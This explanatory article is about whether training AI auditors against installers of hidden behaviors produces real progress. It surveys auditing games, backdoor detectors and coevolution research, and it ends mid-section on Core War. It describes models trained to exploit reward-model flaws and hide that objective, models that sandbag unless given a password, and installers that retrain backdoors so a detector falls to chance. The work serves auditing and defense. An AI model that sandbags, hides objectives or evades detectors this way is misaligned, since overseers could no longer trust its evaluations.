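# When training model auditors against backdoor installers yields real progress

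## Installers, auditors and three meanings of progress

A *hidden behavior* is a tendency trained into a language model that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. For example, a model might answer medical questions well but still favor one drug company's products. If the behavior appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the user's request, it is a *backdoor*. Both people and AI systems do model auditing, which means finding out whether a model has a hidden behavior and, if so, what it is.

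One way to improve an AI auditor is to train it against an *installer*, here an AI system that trains hidden behaviors into models. The *auditor* examines those models, and both sides learn from the results. Computer scientists call this *competitive coevolution*, in which two sides train together and each side's score depends on its results against the other. Researchers have tried it since about 1990 on sorting programs, games and simulated robots, often with disappointing results.

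### One round of the loop

In each round, the installer picks a behavior and trains it into a clean model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models for testing auditors, used sample conversations to train some models and synthetic documents to train others. The auditor then gets the finished model without being told what behavior was trained in. It sends prompts, reads the replies, may also examine the model's internal activity, and reports what it finds. It has to work within a limit, which was 15 turns for an AI auditor trying to recover a planted bias in *How to train your model organism* (2026).

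The experimenter, who knows what the installer did, scores the report. A correct finding counts for the auditor and a miss counts for the installer. Training then updates both sides, strengthening whatever each did before a good score and weakening what it did before a bad one. The next round begins with the changed installer and auditor. Researchers have already run single rounds without this update, called auditing games.

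The hope is that each side gives the other increasingly hard practice. A fixed set of test models offers no more practice once the auditor can solve all of them, while an installer that learns can keep producing harder ones without anyone designing them by hand. The idea is also used well outside auditing. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes several systems that evolve attacks on AI models and use the successful ones to improve the defense.

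Installers and auditors may each adapt only to the other's latest habits. An auditor could learn to look for the style of training example that the present installer tends to use, and have no other way to detect a backdoor when the style changes. Human auditors might do the same. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) warns that its participants, who learned the right answer after each audit, could have done better in later audits by getting to know a researcher's habits. No participant received more than one transcript from the same experiment.

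### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The *detection rate* is the share of models with a hidden behavior in which the auditor finds that behavior. If flagging a model counts as a detection, even when the auditor doesn't identify the behavior, this rate is worthless on its own, because an auditor that flags every model has a detection rate of 100%. It should be reported with the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of clean models that the auditor flags.

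When few models have a hidden behavior, even a small false-alarm rate can make most of an auditor's alarms wrong. If 10 models in 1,000 have one, an auditor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 clean models, so only one alarm in twelve is right. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about half the alarms are right. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) treats the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate as the most important figure, since a company that screens its customers' fine-tuning jobs does not want to block the honest ones.

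A low false-alarm rate is also hard to establish with few models. In a trial game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human auditors looked for models that underperform on purpose and raised no false alarms on three clean ones. Auditors with a 30% false-alarm rate would get the same result on three clean models about one time in three.

The experimenter has to include clean models as well as backdoored ones in the training loop and penalize false alarms, because otherwise training rewards the auditor for flagging every model. The detection rates in the examples below all assume the same low false-alarm rate.

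### The loop as a game

In game theory, a *payoff matrix* records how each strategy does against each opposing one. For auditing, the rows are auditors, the columns are installers and the entries are detection rates. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, one installer plants behaviors through documents and the other through conversations, and each auditor specializes in the traces of one method.

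| | Document installer | Conversation installer |
|---|---|---|
| **Document auditor** | 90% | 30% |
| **Conversation auditor** | 40% | 80% |

The auditor's goal is a high detection rate and the installer's is a low one. One side's gain is the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A *best response* is the choice that does best against a given opponent. Against the document installer, the auditor's best response is the document auditor (90% detection versus 40%). The installer's best response to the document auditor is to switch to conversations, which lowers detection to 30%. The auditor's best response is then to switch too, which raises it to 80%. The installer goes back to documents, which lowers it to 40%, and the auditor goes back to the document method, which returns it to 90%. Both sides are back where they started after passing through all four combinations, which is the simplest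 case of cycling.

The chase can stop if each side uses a *mixed strategy*, a random choice among its options with fixed probabilities. If the auditor uses the document method 40% of the time and the conversation method 60% of the time, its detection rate is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60% against the document installer and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60% against the conversation installer, so the installer cannot lower it. If the installer chooses between its two methods with equal probability, either auditing method gets 60%, so the auditor cannot raise the rate. This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has such an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

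In the example, the document auditor, the conversation auditor and the mixture all average 60% over the two installers. But an installer that learns will find the specialists' weak spots, and their scores will then drop to 30% and 40%, while the mixture stays at 60%.

The equilibrium also holds only for the current table, and training keeps adding rows and columns. The four numbers above don't rule out an installer with a third method that takes the mixture down to 10%.

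### Where the hope came from

A result on sorting networks led computer scientists to take up coevolution. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order, and fewer comparisons are better. For 16 items, people had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to reach 60 by simulated evolution. The program scored 65,536 candidate networks on sample inputs, let the better half reproduce with recombination and mutation, and repeated this for up to 5,000 generations. The best network it found needed 65 comparisons.

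Hillis noticed that much of the computing was wasted. After a few generations almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones. Hillis therefore evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs, and its score was the number of them that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Any flaw that many networks shared became a target, which kept the population of networks from settling on a mediocre design. The best network evolved this way needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

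In auditing, the installer takes the place of the parasites. The evidence for Hillis's result is weaker than its fame suggests. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, complains that Hillis offered no rigorous measurements comparing versions of the method. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, points out that the runs with and without parasites also differed in other settings.

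Miconi also points out, more importantly for auditors, that sorting networks can be tested independently of the parasites. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will correctly sort any input, so 65,536 tests are enough to establish whether a 16-item network works. Nobody has a comparable set of tests for auditors.

The name for the hoped-for escalation came from biology. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) described how an adaptation in predators changes the pressure on their prey, how the prey adapt in turn, and how this can become a runaway "arms race". Dawkins and Krebs did not expect predators to catch more prey, because the prey improve too. They expected improvement to show up in comparisons across time. As Miconi quotes them, modern predators might massacre the prey of the Eocene, tens of millions of years ago, even if they do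 no better against modern prey than Eocene predators did against Eocene prey.

Dawkins and Krebs also listed four ways in which such a race can end.

- One side drives the other to extinction. Nothing dies in a training loop, but an installer that escapes every audit leaves the auditor with nothing but zeros and no clue which change would help.
- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own. If that side is the auditor, the people who built the loop have what they wanted.
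- Both sides reach a mutual local optimum, for which flowers and bees were the example. Neither can gain by a small change, even if much better strategies exist further off.
- The race never settles and goes round in a cycle.

The good outcome is therefore only one of several possibilities, and the others soon appeared in computer experiments. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) includes loss of gradient, mediocre stable states and cycling among the standard problems of coevolution. These correspond to the first, third and fourth items on the list.

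### Local, historical and global progress

Part of the trouble was that "better" had no fixed meaning. Miconi argues that one can call a player better than another only relative to a set of opponents, and that people who wrote about progress had different sets in mind without noticing. Write D(a, i) for the detection rate of auditor a against installer i. A new auditor has made progress over an old one, relative to some set of installers, if its average D over that set is higher. (Other yardsticks are possible, such as the worst case, but the choice of set matters just as much for them.) The set then gives the kind of progress:

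- *Local progress* is doing better against the current opponents.
- *Historical progress* is doing better against all the opponents that have appeared in the run so far.
- *Global progress* is doing better against all possible opponents.

Suppose an auditor has been through nine rounds, and three training methods each produce a successor in round ten. The numbers are again invented.

| | Current installer | All installers of rounds 1–10 | Installers from outside the run |
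|---|---|---|---|
| **Old auditor** | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| **Successor A** | 75% | 55% | 30% |
| **Successor B** | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| **Successor C** | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Successor A has learned to recognize the kind of training example the current installer uses most, but has lost some of its skill with the earlier kinds. This is local progress. Successor B has kept the old skills and added the new one, which is historical progress, but all its skills concern a single line of installers. Successor C also does better on *held-out installers*, which come from outside the training run. This is evidence of global progress but not proof, because the held-out installers are only a sample of those outside the run.

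The score against the current installer is 75% in all three cases, so they cannot be told apart by that score alone. Training optimizes that score, and nothing in the procedure protects skills that the current installer does not test. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, add that if the opponent used for scoring changes every generation, the direction of selection changes too, so a long series of real improvements may produce no overall progress.

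Scores show even local progress only while the installer stays the same. A graph of scores over a whole run compares the new auditor against the new installer with the old auditor against the old installer, so both have changed. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, point out that a rising score may mean the opponent got worse, and a flat score may hide improvement on both sides. In the payoff matrix above, for example, if the conversation installer goes back to documents, the document auditor's score rises from 30% to 90% even though the auditor has learned nothing.

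The gap between local and global progress also appears in current language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacker models trained against a single defender that did not learn improved mainly against that defender and did worse against held-out ones.

Historical progress is easier to mistake for global progress, because an auditor that beats every installer on record looks strong. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, compares this to the familiar machine learning mistake of using the training set as the test set. Nobody can run an auditor against all possible installers, so global progress has to be estimated. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, estimates it using opponents from independent runs.

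Global progress is the kind that matters for auditing, because a real attacker will not be one of the installers from the auditor's training run and may use a method that none of them tried. The installer's own improvement matters only insofar as it makes the auditor better at catching such attackers. The question is therefore when the training loop produces global progress in the auditor.

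## What auditing games have measured so far

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that trained an installer and an auditor against each other for many rounds, then tested the auditor on held-out installers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment with language models. Researchers have instead published auditing games, often with only one round. Each game fills in a few entries of the payoff matrix, but there is much less evidence on how the matrix changes when both sides keep learning.

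### One hidden objective, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game based on the *reward model*, a second model that scores a chat model's answers during training by imitating human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model could learn to exploit them. The installers, a team of people, invented 52 such mistakes, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate even when chocolate is out of place. They trained a model on synthetic documents that presented the mistakes as fact, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

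The installers kept the other five back as a check. The model began to exploit those too, along with new mistakes described only in its prompt. It had therefore learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models rate highly, and not just 47 habits. An auditing game needs a check like this because the experimenter can't grade an auditor's report without knowing what the model learned. The installers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

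Four teams then had up to about three days with the model. To win, a team had to name more than 90% of the 52 mistakes and explain why the model tended to end poems with lines about the poem itself. That habit was one of the five mistakes the installers had held back.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
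| **2** | Model weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| **3** | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| **4** | Queries to the model only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, which people can often label by topic. Team 1 was one researcher, who looked at the features that became active when the model read a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors. One of these features concerned flaws in reward models and led the researcher directly to the synthetic documents. The researcher, who was in New York, finished by 10:49 a.m., before most of the team in California was awake, so the organizers made the others into Team 2.

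All three winning teams succeeded by finding those documents, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million texts they had received. Team 3 wrote the openings of the model's replies and noticed that the continuations kept mentioning reward models, which gave the team something to search for. It had found the documents slightly earlier, when a made-up personal name turned up in two places. Marks and colleagues regard the repeated name as an accident of the set-up that would not help in a real audit.

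The result suggests that access to training data matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about particular tools. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning would have turned up the same documents as Team 1's sparse autoencoder. Team 4 also differed from the other teams in more than its access. Its members came from outside Anthropic, which ran the game, and had one day less for the second part. Team 4 named fewer than 15% of the behaviors, although the model would describe all 52 mistakes to anyone who asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly found them.

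The game had only one model and no clean ones, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate or a detection rate for installers in general. An installer whose training data did not state the key facts outright might have been much harder to catch, even for teams with full access.

### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Human auditors can audit a model blind only once, so it can't be reused with them. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by using an AI agent that begins each audit with no memory of earlier ones. The benchmark includes 14 hidden behaviors, from constant flattery to a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The installers trained each behavior into the same base model in four ways, using either conversations or documents and either a weaker or a stronger form of *adversarial training*, which here means extra training against confessing. This produced 56 models.

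The auditor could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behavior, a generous rule. There were no clean models here either, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report a hidden behavior in a clean model.

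The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. This technique was no better than chatting when the agent had to write the openings itself. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did less well overall, and one meant to push models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

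The installer's training method affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the installer used documents and the weaker adversarial training, but in only 22.2% when the installer used conversations and the stronger form. In the latter group, which was the hardest, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

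*AuditBench* reports that the stronger adversarial training reduced confessions, as intended. Document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before it and about 2% afterwards, while conversation-trained models went from about 9% to about 1%. The best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of audits of document-trained models with the stronger training, compared with 86.6% with the weaker form. On conversation-trained models, the tool's advantage was modest with the weaker training and largely disappeared with the stronger form. A single success rate for a tool therefore means little without a description of the installers.

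Another reason for caution about the tools is that the researchers tuned them on 12 of the models, all from the group with the weaker adversarial training. Tools that work on internal activity then helped with document-trained models from that group, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they did slightly worse than chatting on models with the stronger training. The stronger training may make such tools less useful, but the tools may also have overfit the models they were tuned on.

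*AuditBench* also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, and calls this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To measure a tool alone, the researchers showed its output to a judge model that knew the answer and asked whether it pointed to the hidden behavior. The agent, which didn't know the answer, often failed to make use of such evidence. There were several reasons:

- Agents neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.
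- Some tools produced false leads. Models under the honesty tool often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent went after those.
- The agent drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although summaries of its conversations described exactly that, the agent took it for a tendency to please the user.

Some tools, however, made particular behaviors much easier to find. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words.

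For a training loop, the gap means that each entry in the payoff matrix describes a tool and the agent using it together. The gap may also be a reason for optimism, because the agent in these audits had only instructions and no training in auditing, and training on results might improve its judgment about when to use a tool.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organization FAR.AI, describes the only one of these games that seriously measured false alarms. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. The installers, who were again people, trained some models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password, so the experimenters could confirm that the ability was still there. They also supplied clean models and could give any model harmless oddities, such as switching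 languages in the middle of its reasoning.

After the trial game, both sides learned how they had done, and the installers built five new models for the final game. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The percentages below are the auditors' stated confidence that a model was sandbagging.

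| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Sandbags on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab** | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In phase 1 the auditors were right about one model in five. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, raised false alarms on all three clean models, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. In phase 2 they were right about two. They had now caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but they had also cleared Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average. (The rules required at least 90% confidence for a win, so the auditors probably overstated their suspicions.)

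Most of the auditors' errors came from reading transcripts and trying prompts. An AI agent that they used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious, since a figure so close to half might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors knew to be clean, padded to look larger. They found its mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Prompts raised the scores of both clean and sandbagging models, and the auditors never found a principled way to tell the two apart.

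The auditors got better evidence from models' internal activity. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use this activity to predict whether a model has been asked to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the readings.

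The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct solution to a test question and see how much its score improved. This restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test during the game, but when the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 percentage points. Baobab, which was clean, also gained 10 points on the science test, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

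The auditors gave four correct answers out of five in the trial but only one out of five in phase 1, even though they had gained experience and an extra method. This does not necessarily mean they had become worse, because the installers made only a token effort in the trial and used what they learned from it to build the second set of models. Testing the final game's auditors on the trial models, and the trial's methods on the final models, would have shown how much of the drop came from harder models. However, human auditors who had seen the trial answers could not have audited the trial models blind.

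### Games with several rounds

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which installers and auditors took turns for six rounds. In each round, the installers supplied two models that performed almost equally well on ordinary inputs, but one had an undesired behavior. The auditors had to identify that model and describe the behavior. Random guessing would identify the right model half the time.

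The first round used pairs of small image classifiers. In each pair, one model labeled any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. The best of the auditors' five methods used the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes an image slightly in whatever way most increases the model's error, and compared its effect on the two models. It picked the right model 82% of the time, and every time after a hint led the auditors to look only at trucks, but it never revealed the triangle. The other methods were right 43% to 73% of the time, some on very few pairs. One was right 9 times out of 15, and random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

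The same method worked in round 2, also on image classifiers. When the installers switched to language models, few of the auditors' methods still worked, so they relied mostly on conversation and hints. In round 3 they recovered a model's secret instructions. In round 4 one model gave false medical advice, and the auditors immediately noticed that it had extra components that its twin lacked. They could then identify which model the installers had altered, but not what it did. Even with a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, they found only a tendency toward happy endings.

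Each of the six rounds had a different behavior, and the kind of model changed as well, so the rounds can't be treated as the beginning of an arms race. A success in round 3 followed by a failure in round 4 doesn't show whether the auditors were improving. To measure improvement, the experimenters would have had to bring back earlier behaviors, or keep the type of model fixed while both teams adapted.

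TrojAI, a much larger program on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, had the same limitation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its results. According to IARPA, research teams in each round developed detectors on specially prepared data sets and saw their results on a public leaderboard. A separate test team then analyzed where the detectors worked. The program started with image classifiers and moved on to language processing, game-playing agents and eventually large language models.

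Two approaches stood out. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models, but did much worse on large ones. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, particularly as models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of new work whenever the domain changed. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

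TrojAI gave the auditors years of practice, and their methods developed. The installers, however, were there to test detectors in one application after another, and nobody rewarded them for defeating the leading detector at the time. TrojAI also found that clean models often have "natural" backdoors, which are shortcuts they picked up by accident from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. This complicates scoring, because an auditor that reports one has found a real weakness but may be scored as raising a false alarm. None of these games settles whether skill at finding planted behaviors carries over to behaviors that nobody planted.

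### Whether one detector wins everywhere

Two papers from 2026 compare many detectors on many backdoors, which lets us check whether one auditor does best against every installer. If one did, choosing an auditor would be easy, and the auditor's side would have no reason to cycle between strategies. The detectors in these papers judge inputs as they arrive or repair the model, instead of auditing a whole model in advance, so their scores are not the detection rates of an auditing game. The comparison still has the same form.

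Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from a small set of trusted inputs. They repeatedly make small changes to the model's parameters and record how its error on each input changes. The errors on two ordinary inputs that rely on the same parts of the model tend to rise and fall together. An input that sets off a backdoor relies on other parts, so its error follows the errors on the trusted inputs less closely.

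They tested three versions of this detector and seven older defenses on image classifiers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a defense stops attacks without harming ordinary performance. A defense that changes nothing gets 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best defense depended on the backdoor type. One version of the new detector led on four of the seven types and another version on one, while the older defenses DDE and NC led on the other two, SIG and SSBA. The older defenses' two wins were enough to produce, with measured numbers, the chase from the invented example of document and conversation installers.

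| | SIG | SSBA |
|---|---|---|
| **DDE** | 0.972 | 0.909 |
| **NC** | 0.500 | 0.959 |

The best backdoor against DDE is SSBA, the best defense against SSBA is NC, the best backdoor against NC is SIG, and the best defense against SIG is DDE again. Yet the auditor gains little by mixing detectors. At the equilibrium, it would use DDE about 88% of the time and be guaranteed a score of 0.915, compared with 0.909 for using DDE alone. The ranking of detectors can thus change from one backdoor to the next without much consequence. The changes matter when a detector's weakest results are very low, as with NC, which had no effect on five of the seven backdoor types.

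A defense can also be valuable without coming first. When the new detectors were included in the comparison, an older defense called ANP did not score highest on any of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors, but its lowest score was 0.902. Every other older defense fell below 0.7 on at least one type. The lowest score matters most if the installer can choose the backdoor. This advantage depended on the data, since ANP averaged only 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more categories.

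A clearer leader emerged when the detector could examine all the test inputs together. The version of the new method that does this came first on six of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors and had the highest average on all four image data sets. It has an advantage over a defender who must judge each input on arrival, because it sees many triggered inputs side by side.

Keenan and colleagues' detector scored highest in all eight of their comparisons on language models. They measured detection by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Their detector scored at least 0.982 in every comparison, while the second-best detector varied. In one comparison, the installer had prepared the backdoor against detectors that read internal activity. The older detectors,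 which were all of that kind, scored between 0.365 and 0.910. The new one scored 1.000, but nobody had prepared a backdoor against it.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that sort texts into categories and give a short reason. Their detector checks how much of the reason has a basis in the text, since a backdoor often changes the category without producing a matching reason. They tested it on all 40 combinations of four types of backdoor, five data sets and two language models. In every combination, it had the highest AUROC and let the fewest attacks through, while rejecting at most 3.7% of clean inputs. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in most combinations but fell to 0.749 in the worst, where about half the attacks got past.

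The installer then trained against this detector, using one of the data sets and one of the models. The AUROC fell to between 0.365 and 0.565 for the four backdoor types, about what guessing would give (0.5). A second check that required more computation raised it to between 0.630 and 0.670. Even when the auditor accepted false alarms on 10% of clean inputs, between 46% and 63% of attacks succeeded.

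A detector can beat all its rivals on every installer tested and still fail against the next one. The 40 wins show that the detector is good against installers developed without knowledge of it. Keenan and colleagues' result on language models may or may not be as fragile, and only testing their method against an installer trained to evade it could settle that.

### Which side adapted, and how often

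The experiments differ most in how much each side could learn from the other. In the table, "adapted" means a side changed its methods in response to its opponent or to its results against that opponent.

| Experiment | Installer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Did not adapt; one model | Did not adapt; one audit per team |
| *AuditBench* | Adapted once, to an automated questioner instead of the auditor | Researchers tuned its tools on 12 of the models |
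| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Adapted once, after the trial | Learned the trial results; could train models in phase 2 |
| Balappanawar and colleagues | New behavior in each of six rounds | Chose new methods from round to round |
| Reese and colleagues | New data sets each round, not aimed at the leading detector | Adapted over many rounds |
| Keenan and colleagues | Prepared one backdoor against older detectors | Did not adapt |
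| Liu and Zou | Adapted once, to the detector | Answered once, with a second check |

In the sandbagging game and in Liu and Zou's study, each side had roughly one chance to respond. In both, the auditors did much worse once the installers had adapted. This suggests that results against installers who have never faced the auditor overestimate how well auditors would do when both sides keep adapting. But two cases are too few for a general rule, and the auditors had little opportunity to recover.

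Several experiments come closer to training auditors and backdoor installers together, but none fully does so. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) alternated between updating backdoored models and updating a detector, but it used small image and speech networks, and the attacker ran both sides with a stand-in for the real detector. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) let only the side that wrote the training data practice, against a screen that stayed the same. *GPT-Red* trains both sides together, but its attackers write prompts and plant nothing in the models they attack.

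The work required in every round may be one reason why nobody has trained auditors against installers in a loop. For each behavior in *AuditBench*, the installers needed 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, and the researchers ran 16 audits per model and tool to get a reliable success rate.

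## Cycling between strategies

In *cycling*, each side drops a strategy when the opponent learns to counter it, then rediscovers the strategy once the opponent has lost that counter. The earlier chase between document and conversation methods is an example. Cycling is also called *Red Queen dynamics*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

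### Three auditors and three installers

In this invented example, each installer plants a different kind of hidden behavior. Each auditor is good at detecting one kind, mediocre at another and poor at the third.

| | Installer B1 | Installer B2 | Installer B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A1** | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| **Auditor A2** | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| **Auditor A3** | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

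Training starts with A1 against B1, and A1 detects B1 90% of the time. The two sides then take turns switching to whatever works best against the other's current strategy.

1. The installer switches to B3, and detection falls to 10%.
2. The auditor switches to A3, and detection rises to 90%.
3. The installer switches to B2, and detection falls to 10%.
4. The auditor switches to A2, and detection rises to 90%.
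5. The installer switches to B1, and detection falls to 10%.
6. The auditor switches back to A1, and detection rises to 90%.

Each of the three auditor updates in this run raised detection from 10% to 90%. But every auditor averages 50% over the three installers, so the updates did not improve average detection. Even a check against earlier installers can mislead at first. After step 2 the run has produced only B1 and B3, and A3 averages 70% against those two while A1 averages 50%. This looks like historical progress until the run produces B2, which brings both averages to 50%.

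The cause is *intransitivity*, the rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The loop here has six links instead of three because auditors play only against installers.

A better auditor would not necessarily end the cycle. Suppose a fourth auditor, A4, detects each of the three installers 65% of the time. It is the best of the four on average, but one of the specialists always detects the current installer 90% of the time, so training against the current installer never leads to A4. Training against the last two installers doesn't either, because one of the specialists always averages 70% against those two. A4 scores highest only if auditors are scored against all three.

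### Robots that rediscovered old tricks

The best-known demonstration of cycling in machines is Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998). They simulated two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimeters wide. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey could move twice as fast, but it had only infrared sensors, which detected objects within 3 or 4 centimeters and did not cover every direction. The predator won if it touched the prey within a time limit, and otherwise the prey won.

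A small neural network controlled each robot, and evolution set the strengths of its connections. Each generation had 100 predators and 100 prey. Each robot faced the best opponents of the ten preceding generations, and the 20 most successful robots on each side each produced five slightly mutated offspring. Nolfi and Floreano ran this for 100 generations and repeated the experiment ten times. They also ran it on real robots, with similar results, although some of the simulated strategies did not appear there.

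In every repetition the predators moved between two kinds of strategy, either chasing the prey or staying in roughly the same area and attacking only when the prey was in a particular position. The prey either kept still near a wall and fled if they sensed a predator, or drove around fast all the time. The table gives the usual winner for each pairing.

| | Prey keeps still | Prey keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
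| **Predator chases** | Predator | Prey |
| **Predator waits** | Prey | Predator |

A chasing predator can approach still prey from a side their sensors don't cover, but prey that keep moving are too fast for it. A predator that waits can catch moving prey when they come close, but it never reaches prey that keep still. Once prey stop moving, chasing works again.

In the repetition with the best results, the prey started moving constantly in generation 21, abandoned this strategy in generation 36, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. The predators started waiting in generation 10, switched to chasing in generation 38, and went back to waiting in generation 57. The prey usually switched first and the predators followed, but the order was less tidy than the table implies, since the predators returned to waiting just before the prey started moving again. Nolfi and Floreano point out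 that each strategy had many variants, that no variant won every time, and that a population could contain several at once.

Testing the best robots of each generation against the best opponents of all generations showed no overall improvement, on average, in 100 generations. The ten-generation memory did not prevent this. The prey kept moving for 15 generations and the predators waited for 28, which was long enough for all ten remembered opponents to be of one kind. (Drawing opponents from all earlier generations reduced the cycling.)

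#### A camera for the prey

The prey sometimes found a strategy that might have ended the cycle. They circled slowly until they sensed a predator and then sped away, which could in principle work against both chasing and waiting. It often failed because the prey had no sensors on the rear left and rear right, so they noticed some predators too late.

Nolfi and Floreano therefore gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and left everything else unchanged, including the ten-generation memory. Both sides now improved over the generations when tested against opponents from the whole run, although the prey won more often. The researchers' explanation is that the original prey could refine a strategy only so far, so once the predators had adapted, only a sudden change of strategy could help. With the camera, the prey could keep improving their existing strategy, which put selection pressure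 on the predators to do the same.

This fits the failure of the circling strategy, but the camera also made the prey stronger, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. A later study of a similar task, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, gave both sides all-round vision and larger neural networks, and all four of its training methods led to global progress in the long run. That also fits the explanation, but those methods chose opponents more carefully too.

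The longer arms race did not produce robots that could beat every opponent. Nolfi and Floreano took the best robots from these experiments, stopped them from changing, and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. Within 100 generations, the new opponents won almost every time. They conclude that some tasks may have no strategy that works against every opponent. They argue that in such tasks the best either side can do is adapt to the other's current strategy, so cycling is not a failure.

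That argument is of little help to an auditor, which has to catch attackers from outside the loop. Progress is also possible without a perfect strategy. In the invented example, A4 misses 35% of hidden behaviors but is still clearly better than the specialists.

#### Cycles in programs written by a language model

Cycles and progress can also occur in the same run. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round the model had to produce a program that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers repeated this from 96 starting programs and counted the groups of three winners in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a.

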